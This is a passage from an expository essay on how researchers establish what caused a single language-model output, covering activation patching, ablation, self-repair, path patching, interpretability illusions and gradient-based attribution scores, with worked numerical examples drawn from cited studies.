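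Halpern accepts that no version of the definition can handle the bodyguard example by itself. He proposes ignoring imagined situations that are less normal than what really happened, an idea he developed earlier in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). It isn't obvious what "normal" should mean for activations. One option would be to allow only combinations of activations that occur when the model reads ordinary text, but this would need defending. Albantakis and colleagues are more critical of the whole approach, objecting that researchers have repeatedly adjusted such definitions to fit new counterexamples, mostly with yes-or-no variables, which gives little reason to trust the definitions in large networks where nobody has clear intuitions.

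### Chains that don't carry through

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that standard experiments share these weaknesses: tests that change one component at a time miss redundant causes, and causal dependence does not always pass along a chain.

Mueller illustrates the second complaint with a hiker who ducks a rolling boulder and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, in a network, A can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the output, while A hardly affects the output, for example because A also triggers something that offsets B. An arrow from A to B and another from B to "Paris" therefore don't establish that A was a cause of "Paris", which has to be tested separately.

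If B depends on A and the output depends on B, the output is more likely to depend on A when every path from A to the output runs through B and A can put B into any of its possible states. Mueller expects few heads, neurons or features to be such bottlenecks, because many paths connect the parts of a network. The whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to be a helpful unit of explanation.

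Researchers also cannot discard everything that has no measurable effect on the output, because some of it may help explain why an important feature activates. Earlier work had found a feature that helps Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continue numbered lists, but not what activates that feature. Mueller reran the analysis with the feature's activation, instead of the next token, as the outcome to explain. Mueller found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The analysis also found features for citations, which may reflect the texts in the sample more than the way the model continues lists. Including every local cause, however, would soon make an explanation unreadable.

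For redundant causes, Mueller recommends more varied inputs, searches over groups of components, and small test networks with redundancy built in. He also suggests both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not. Activating a component works in the overdetermined toy case: if both components start at 0, the lead is −1, and making A write 3 raises it to 2. It fails in the backup case because B already writes 3 when A is absent, and activating A switches B off, so the researcher has to hold B fixed.

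How often this matters in practice is less clear. Backups occur in language models, but Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. The effects of components usually add up, so removing one normally changes the scores at least a little, even if the top word stays the same.

### Computing actual causes

Searching for every actual cause takes a lot of computation. Each variable can be part of the suspected cause, held at its actual value, or left free to respond, so n variables allow up to 3ⁿ combinations.

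In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) carried out this search for small trained networks. The possible causes were yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has high expenses, rather than components inside the network. Equations described how one fact affects another. To save time, the algorithm calculates the range of predictions that a group of combinations could produce. It discards the group if no combination in it could change the outcome and splits the group if this is unclear.

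The main test used a network with 480 hidden units. On a machine with a data-centre GPU, the median search took 3.6 seconds with 6 variables and 34.5 seconds with 28. With 30 variables, a third of the searches reached the 180-second limit, and with 34 they all did. The number of variables affected the time much more than the size of the network did. With 10 variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units made little difference. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations, compared with 2 × 10¹³ for 28 variables.

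The searches also suggest that a prediction often has more than one cause. Of the 115 searches that finished, 69 percent found several minimal causes, 13 percent found exactly one, and 18 percent found none.

Sampling takes less computation. The method in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) randomly chooses what to change and what to hold fixed, then averages the results into a score for each candidate cause. In the paper's example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have got her the loan. But she never failed a credit check, and if that fact is held fixed, changing her gender would have got her the loan. The method correctly ranks gender above credit only if it holds such facts fixed.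 Its main risk is missing a cause that shows up only under a rare choice of what to hold fixed.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, applied the idea to language models. It studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and others back them up. When the researchers disrupted each group without holding anything else fixed, the backups appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 on the logit difference compared with 0.14 for the main heads. When they included runs that held later components at their original values, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

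These figures are averages over many prompts, so they don't identify the cause of any one completion. Holding components fixed also didn't always improve the results. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to search for the heads behind a task, holding every eligible component fixed worsened all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one measure and worsened the other two.

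### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A component is necessary for an output if changing it alone, with the rest of the model free to respond, makes the output disappear. It is sufficient if the output survives when everything else changes and only that component stays as it was. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on testing circuits, uses essentially these two questions. The answers come apart in the toy cases, and a third case, in which "Paris" needs both components, completes the picture:

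| Case | Lead | Is A necessary? | Is A sufficient? | Status of A under the 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A + B − 4 | Yes | No | Cause |
| Overdetermination | min(A + B, 3) − 1 | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Backup | A + B − 1 | No | Yes | Cause |

In real models, disrupting a component and restoring it can give very different measures of its importance. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium on the name-completion task by how much disrupting each one reduced performance, and again by how much restoring each one recovered. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order.

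A contributing cause pushes towards the output, but it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The head in the France example supplies 1.5 of the 2.0 lead over "Rome". The head is not necessary for the word "Paris" if the software always takes the top token, but it is necessary for a lead above 1.0. Whether a contribution counts as necessary can therefore depend on how precisely we describe the outcome.

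People who say "because" rarely mean that the cause was sufficient by itself. Someone who says that a model answered "Paris" because a head copied information about France usually means that the head made a real contribution in the actual circumstances. Halpern observes that what people call causes in everyday language are often only parts of causes under his definition. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which Halpern also discusses, is close to this everyday use. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, so A is a cause in all three toy cases. The support for this reading of "because" comes mostly from judgments about examples. People also leave out causes they take for granted, such as the unembedding matrix, without which the model could not have produced a word.

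Someone told that A contributed to "Paris" may still infer that the model would have produced a different output without A, which is false in two of the three cases.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often invite such inferences. They sort claims by the three levels of Pearl's "ladder", from lowest to highest: what tends to occur together, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in one particular case. In their example of the highest level, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output on that run if its layer-5 activations had been the ones from a sentence about the Colosseum.

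Joshi and colleagues hold that answering this question requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, in addition to swapping the activations. This requirement is easy to meet for a claim about the activations themselves, because the network's equations are such a model and the researcher can record the prompt and any random draw. It is harder to meet for a claim about a concept, such as the network's knowledge of the tower's location, because the researcher must then show that the swapped activations carry that concept and nothing else that matters.

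In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. In 53.5 percent of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure fell to 47 percent after leaving out phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit" for a circuit the researchers happened to find. A language model did the main classification, and the seven models that repeated it agreed only moderately with one another. The study did not test whether the underlying findings were correct.

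## What do patching and ablation show about one output?

The swap that Joshi and colleagues describe, between a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, is an example of activation patching, and so is dragging a cell in PatchLens. Ablation is a cruder method that overwrites the activation with zeros, an average or a value from an unrelated text. Most causal claims about the inside of a language model rely on one of these two methods, and each can mislead in ways that matter more for a single output than for an average over thousands.

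### One patch, step by step

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in". The procedure below follows the one that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4.
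2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt. Researchers call this the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the prompt. The same difference, still "Paris" minus "Rome", is −2.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP block at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute.
4. Read the logit difference again. Suppose it is now 2.5, so the model places the Colosseum in Paris.

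The usual summary is a recovery score, which gives the shift as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean difference. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. Researchers then repeat the experiment at other places in the model. For a 32-layer model and a five-token prompt, patching the residual stream once per layer and position takes 160 runs, so many researchers use gradients to approximate the results.

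A recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the activation supplied three quarters of the cause. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) reports patching the residual streams of four open models on pairs of short Python programs. The programs in a pair differed in one or two small places, such as whether a cue in a comment or name contained "even" or "odd". In one pair, the code returned True but the altered cue implied False. In Qwen2.5 7B, copying activations from the run with the misleading cue had its strongest effects at the word "odd" in an early layer, then at a "0" in the code, and then at the final token in the last layers.

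Across all the pairs, the median best recovery was 1.01 at the changed words, 0.52 at the tokens in between and 1.00 at the final token. These add up to far more than 1 because the same information passes through one place after another, and replacing it at any of them affects everything downstream. Part of the result is true by construction, because replacing the changed word's vector before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt.

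The score can also make a negligible effect look large. If the two original runs differ by only 0.05 logits, a shift of 0.04 counts as 80 percent recovery. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore checked their results after excluding runs with a gap below 0.10. An explanation of a single output that uses this score should also include the raw logits.

### The second prompt fixes the question

The Colosseum patch tests why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Rome", but it doesn't show how the features shared by the two prompts affect the answer. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, and both answers are cities. A component that makes the model name a city rather than a country probably has much the same activation in both runs. Copying that activation across would change little, even if the component is essential to the answer.

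The second prompt determines what patching can locate. To find what determines which fact the model recalls about the Colosseum, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using one prompt about its city and another about its country. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence can locate where the model represents the language. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out components that distinguish the two people, but not components that only detect that the sentence is about a political leader.

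Patching gives more specific results when the two prompts differ only slightly. For example, the right answer to "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the right answer "John", without adding a new name or changing the first sentence. A patch between these two prompts traces only what depends on who gave the milk. Replacing all the names changes much more, so more components will show an effect, and it becomes harder to tell what each one does.

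### Restoring an answer and breaking it

In denoising, the researcher copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer when the rest of the model has processed the other prompt. In noising, the researcher copies an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to test whether the original value is necessary to keep "Paris".

The two tests can give opposite verdicts on the same component. Suppose that components A and B both feed a later component that promotes "Paris":

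| How the later component uses A and B | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: it needs both | "Paris" does not return | The model loses "Paris" |
| OR: either is enough | "Paris" returns | "Paris" survives |
| ADDER: their contributions add up | Part of the lead returns | The model loses part of the lead |

Denoising alone will therefore miss A in the AND case, and noising alone will miss it in the OR case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as AND if only noising revealed it, as OR if only denoising did, and as ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they cut connections one or two at a time. Cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two, while cutting one OR connection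 did little. In the name-completion task, components joined by OR gates almost always had the same function, while those joined by AND gates typically had different ones.

Even if restoring one component is sufficient to recover an output, other components may also be necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary.

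Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact measure of how far the two tests disagree. In the Eiffel Tower example, denoising one activation raised the logit difference from −2 to 2.5, an effect of 4.5. Suppose that noising the same activation lowers the difference only from 4 to 3, an effect of 1. The interaction between the activation and the rest of the model is then

clean − denoised − noised + corrupted = 4 − 2.5 − 3 + (−2) = −3.5

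which is also the noising effect minus the denoising effect, 1 − 4.5. If the effects had simply added up, noising would have cost the full 4.5, left the difference at −0.5 and changed the answer to "Rome". The large negative interaction means that the rest of the model could mostly manage without this activation, as in the OR case. The calculation needs only four runs, so a researcher can do it for the very prompt in question.

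Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when everything after the patch is almost linear between them. Their experiments fit this result. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. The correlation dropped to 0.509 in the name-completion task when the second prompt used entirely different names.

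### How the choice of measure changes the result

The same patch can look partial or complete depending on what the researcher measures. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, logit differences of 4 and −2 correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of 98.2 and 11.9 percent. The table shows how much of the gap a strong patch and a weak one recover:

| Measure | Patch that raises the logit difference to 2.5 | Patch that raises it to −0.5 |
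|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 75% | 25% |
| Probability of "Paris" | 93% | 30% |
| Whether "Paris" ranks first | 100% | 0% |

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits directly. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They advise against using rankings to search for components, because whichever contribution happens to cross the threshold gets all the credit.

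However, the logit difference can rise because "Rome" lost support rather than because "Paris" gained it. Suppose a patch disrupts the computation and leaves the two cities with equal logits. The difference goes from −2 to 0, a recovery of 33 percent, even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately usually reveals this. The ranking also matters when explaining why the model produced a particular word, because it determines whether a patch would have changed the word under greedy selection. It is therefore best to report the logit difference together with the top word.

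### What happens when a component is removed?

Ablation doesn't need a matching second prompt, so it can test more broadly whether the output depended on a component at all. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output over many texts, and resample ablation with its output on some other text, often chosen at random. If the model then stops answering "Paris", the component may have carried information about the landmark, or the fact that the text is in English or is a statement about a place.

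All these methods put the model into states it would not normally enter. A component may never output exactly zero on real text, and its average output over recipes, computer code and news reports may not match its output on any text. Resampling inserts a value that did occur, but alongside activations from a different text. Patching between two similar prompts also creates a mismatch, since part of the model then processes the Eiffel Tower while the rest processes the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between similar prompts because the mismatch tends to be smaller.

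Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured a side effect of ablation. Removing a component often shrinks the final vector, and the rescaling before the unembedding then amplifies whatever is left, because it depends on the vector's size. They ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, and looked at the tokens to which the head had contributed most. The rescaling amplified the rest of the vector on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had supported that token. A researcher who looked at only one of those predictions would have concluded that the head opposed the answer.

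Another method, often called causal tracing, adds random noise to the embeddings of some words in the original prompt, so no second prompt is needed. Its results depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which the model still gave the correct answer with slightly less noise than the original researchers used, so there was nothing to restore.

The same ablation can also be stronger on one prompt than on another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge whether a statement is true or false. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. On a scale of "dose", these values are +1 and −1, and the midpoint, 4, is 0 because it favours neither answer. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement does. For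 a pair of statements with activations of 5 and 3, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. Comparing two outputs by how much zero ablation changed each of them can therefore mislead.

### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation may have little effect if later components compensate for the loss. Real models do this too, and the toy backup case in the previous section showed why it matters when judging what caused an output.

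The best-known example is GPT-2 small's name-completion task, in which some attention heads back up the ones that copy the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main copying heads, and the average lead of the right name over the other fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

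In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed that such compensation also occurs outside GPT-2 small, in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then compared how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

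In the examples shown, a later attention layer added more after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits. At that rate, an attention layer that directly contributed 2.0 logits would appear from ablation alone to contribute only about 0.6. Researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

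The 70 percent figure cannot be used to correct the result for a single output. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads, rather than whole layers, on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the same head, self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. On average across many layers, rescaling of the final vector made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough guide.

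These experiments are now two or three years old. The newer study by Ahmad and colleagues covers Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, open models from 2024, and it challenges the idea that backups wait for something to fail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. The researchers varied the dose applied to these core neurons and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. A backup that switches on after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. The responses were instead close to straight lines:

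contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The lines, fitted at three doses, predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. Of the 81 directions that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions "counterweights". One neuron in Gemma opposed the verdict by 2.1 in the normal run, but its effect moved to +3.9 as the researchers reversed the core signal more strongly. On this account, ablation removes the signal that a counterweight was already opposing, rather than activating a backup.

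The finding affects how a researcher should explain one output, because a counterweight contributes to the original answer by holding its score down, while an idle backup contributes nothing. As in the toy cases, removing only the suspected backup helps to distinguish the two. Even in GPT-2 small, the documented backups were not completely idle, since together they already added 0.57 to the lead. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten heads they could test in that circuit behaved as counterweights. Their work on the newer models covers only one task with a one-word answer, and none of the four models has more than 9 billion parameters, so how strongly the largest current systems compensate is still an open question.

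To find hidden backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate component, first in the intact model and then after removing a set of main components. They rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best comparison method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so general disruption alone does not explain the result. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a known pattern-copying circuit better than random heads did. The main limitation is that someone has to specify the main components first.

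### Direct and indirect effects

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it. If patching head A raises the lead of "Paris" by 3, A may have affected the output directly, or it may have changed the input to a later MLP block, B, which then affected the output. Path patching distinguishes these cases by letting the new value of A reach only one destination.

Suppose B receives A's clean value while every other component still receives the corrupted one, and the lead rises by 2. When only the final output receives the clean value, the lead rises by 1. In this example, A acts mostly through B. In a real model, the two increases may not add up to the total, because the effect along one path can depend on what arrives along another.

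Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A's contribution and then strengthens or partly cancels it. The explanation "A supplied the fact and B turned it into a word" fits only the first structure. A path patch from A directly to the output distinguishes the two because it has no effect in the first.

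Components at earlier token positions influence the next word only indirectly. McGrath and colleagues point out that information from these components must pass through at least one attention head to reach the final position. A direct-effect measurement alone would therefore miss whatever the model did at "Eiffel" and "Tower".

Path patching has also complicated the account of self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on a group of attention heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M. Removing these heads completely increased the average contribution of selected backup heads. Removing only what the retrieval heads sent directly to the backups left the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower. The increase after full removal must therefore depend at least partly on changes other than the loss of this direct input.

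### Can a patch create the mechanism it seems to find?

A whole component usually carries many pieces of information, so researchers also patch single directions within it. Let v be a direction of length one, and let p_A and p_B be how far the activations from prompts A and B extend along it. Patching from A into B gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can produce a convincing but misleading result. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0 on the Colosseum prompt, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole activation, (4, 0), into the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer, because the second number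 is still 0.

Now patch only along the diagonal between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2. Here p_A is 4/√2 and p_B is 0, so the patched activation is

(0, 0) + (4/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

The patch changes the second number to 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer moves towards "Paris". The direction combines a number that differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer with a number that affects the answer but is the same on both prompts. Patching both together makes the direction seem to encode the landmark. Makelov and colleagues call the number that affects the answer a dormant pathway.

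Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. An optimisation procedure picked out a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to the problem because their hidden activations contain more numbers than their outputs, so changes along many directions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they do not reject the technique altogether.

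Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but said the examples had moved the field forward.

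Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same algebra is also consistent with a component containing two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other. In that case, patching just one of them would expose something real. But they find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

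A simple extra check for one output is to patch the whole component as well as the single direction. Suppose patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole component does not. Whether the direction was dormant or something cancelled its effect, the component made no net difference to the choice of "Paris" rather than "Rome" when a researcher patched it into the Colosseum run. Without more evidence, it would be wrong to cite that direction as the reason for the original answer.

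### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that where causal tracing locates a fact in a model does not predict where editing the fact works. Researchers have often used editing to confirm where a fact is stored. They use causal tracing to find a layer that seems to hold the fact, alter that layer's weights, and check whether the model's answer changes.

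On its own, a successful edit is weak confirmation of a tracing result. It doesn't show that edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, or that editing this particular component is necessary. It also doesn't rule out that editing another place would have worked better. Many earlier studies relied on such edits without making these comparisons.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a certain small edit of the weights. They suggest that such an edit can therefore also work by switching on a dormant pathway, even if the weights never stored the fact. This would explain why editing can succeed in so many places, but it also means a successful edit is not evidence that the model used those weights when it first answered.

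The mismatch does not by itself show that causal tracing is wrong, because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing tests which activations can restore "Paris" on this prompt, while editing tests which weights someone could change to make the model answer "Rome" in future. An engineer who wants to correct a false answer needs the editing result, but someone investigating why the model gave that answer needs the tracing result and has to defend it with evidence other than a successful edit.

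### What a result licenses for one generation

The statements below concern one token that the model produced after a known prompt, compared with one named alternative.

- If copying the clean activation into the other run restores the token, that activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to produce it. The model might have managed without the activation, and earlier components may have done the work of computing it.
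- If copying the clean activation fails to restore the token, the activation was not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary together with something else.
- If replacing the activation in the original run changes the token, the output depended on that activation having its actual value rather than the replacement value. With ablation, the loss may reflect general damage, so the claim is stronger if several different replacements have the same effect and the logit of the original token falls.
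- If replacing the activation leaves the token unchanged, the token would have survived that particular replacement. Before concluding that the component played no part, a researcher should check that the logit difference also stayed the same and repeat the test with later components held at their original values. Even then, the result does not cover anything the component contributed equally on both prompts.
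- If patching a single direction changes the token, that direction can steer the output. To claim that the model used it here, a researcher also needs evidence that the direction's normal values on this prompt made a difference.

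## How well do attribution scores stand in for interventions?

Exact patching takes one run of the model per component, which soon becomes impractical. A 1,024-token prompt produces about 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. An activation's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes very slightly. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all activations at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates a saving of about 30,000-fold for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

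The speed comes from assuming that the output keeps changing at the same rate however far an activation moves. Most of the errors described below arise where that assumption fails.

### Attention weights and saliency maps

Early explanations of language models often displayed attention weights. These show where a head copies from, but not what it copies or whether later components use it.

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image, or the words of a prompt, by how strongly the output responds to them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which erased everything the classifiers had learned. Maps of plain gradients changed, while maps from some other methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely did. Maps from these other methods can look convincing because they trace the outlines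 of objects, but they can't explain what a model learned to look for.

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the right map would be. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad method from a badly behaved model. Scores for internal components are easier to check, since a researcher can patch the component and compare the effect with the score.

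### Four scores and what they measure

In the table, F is the output being explained, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

| Score | Formula | Question about one output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | v · (u_Paris − u_Rome) | How much did this component's own output add to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome"? |
| Gradient times input | x × ∂F/∂x | How much would F fall if x went to zero and F kept changing at its current rate? |
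| Attribution patching | (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a | Roughly how much would F change if a researcher replaced activation a with a′ from another prompt? |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x′) × average of ∂F/∂x on the straight path from x′ to x | What share of the difference between this output and the output on a baseline x′ belongs to this input? |

Direct logit attribution splits the final logits as described in the first section and needs no gradients. Here v is what the component writes at the last position, and the two u's are the unembedding vectors of the two words. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses this score to rank attention heads but does not assume that it equals the effect of an intervention, because later components and the final rescaling can respond nonlinearly.

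A head can therefore score highly even if a later component subtracts everything it added, as in the earlier example of canceling effects. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that this erasure can make the scores misleading in GELU-4L, a small language model.

Attribution patching is the closest of the four to a real patch. In the Eiffel Tower example, copying one activation into the Colosseum run raised the logit difference from −2 to 2.5, an effect of 4.5. Treat the activation as a single number that is 1 on the Colosseum prompt and 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and suppose the gradient in the Colosseum run is 1.2:

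score = (4 − 1) × 1.2 = 3.6

The score is 0.9 too low because the gradient rises steadily along the path, from 1.2 to 1.8. The gradient at the midpoint is 1.5, which would give exactly 4.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) likewise reports that midpoint gradients gave a close estimate at one place in the model. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, usually by sampling points along it. Its scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, a property called completeness.

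### Saturation and the choice of baseline

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Let x be 3 and the baseline 0. The true effect of x is f(3) − f(0) = 1, but the gradient at 3 is 0:

gradient times input = 3 × 0 = 0

On the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3:

integrated gradients = (3 − 0) × 1/3 = 1

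Researchers call the flat part saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function, with an input of 2, to argue that plain gradients are unsuitable for attribution. Attribution patching can either underestimate or overestimate the effect of changing the input to this function. If the input starts at 3, the method estimates that moving it to 0 would change nothing. If the input starts at 0, the method estimates that moving it to 3 would add 3 × 1 = 3, which is three times the actual change.

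The integrated gradients score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 2, the whole path is flat and the score is 0. With a baseline of −1, the gradient is 1 for half the path, and the score is 4 × 1/2 = 2. All three scores are correct, because f(3) exceeds f(0) by 1, f(2) by 0 and f(−1) by 2. A baseline is therefore another form of the contrast that any question about an output needs. Researchers often use a black image as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text, but neither always represents a neutral absence of information. *FlyHack* (2026), which tested attribution on a model of fly vision, found that the scores ranked important connections highly with every baseline it used, but that their sizes were meaningful only for the intervention they were built for.

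In language models, saturation is a particular problem for attention. If a head puts a weight of 0.01 on a token, its raw attention score for that token has to rise by about ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 before the weight becomes large. The gradient at the starting point gives little sign of this. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution scores with real patches in Pythia-12B on a prompt about Barcelona. They found that many of the important activations the attribution scores missed were queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. Recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model fixed most of these misses and took less computation than two extra runs.

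How often changes in attention matter depends on the patch. In the experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a whole activation kept 90 percent of its effect even with the attention weights frozen, so only a small part of that effect depended on changes in where the head attended.

### Why the scores don't add up

Suppose an output is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two components. Both are 0 on the baseline, and on the actual prompt x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1.

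| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch each alone into the baseline run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each alone from the actual run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are exact interventions, but the effects in neither row add up to the joint effect of 1, because each component's effect depends on the other. Integrated gradients scores add up to 1 by construction, but they give x₂ no credit even though the output would fall to 0 without it. Another method averages over the orders in which the two components could change and gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

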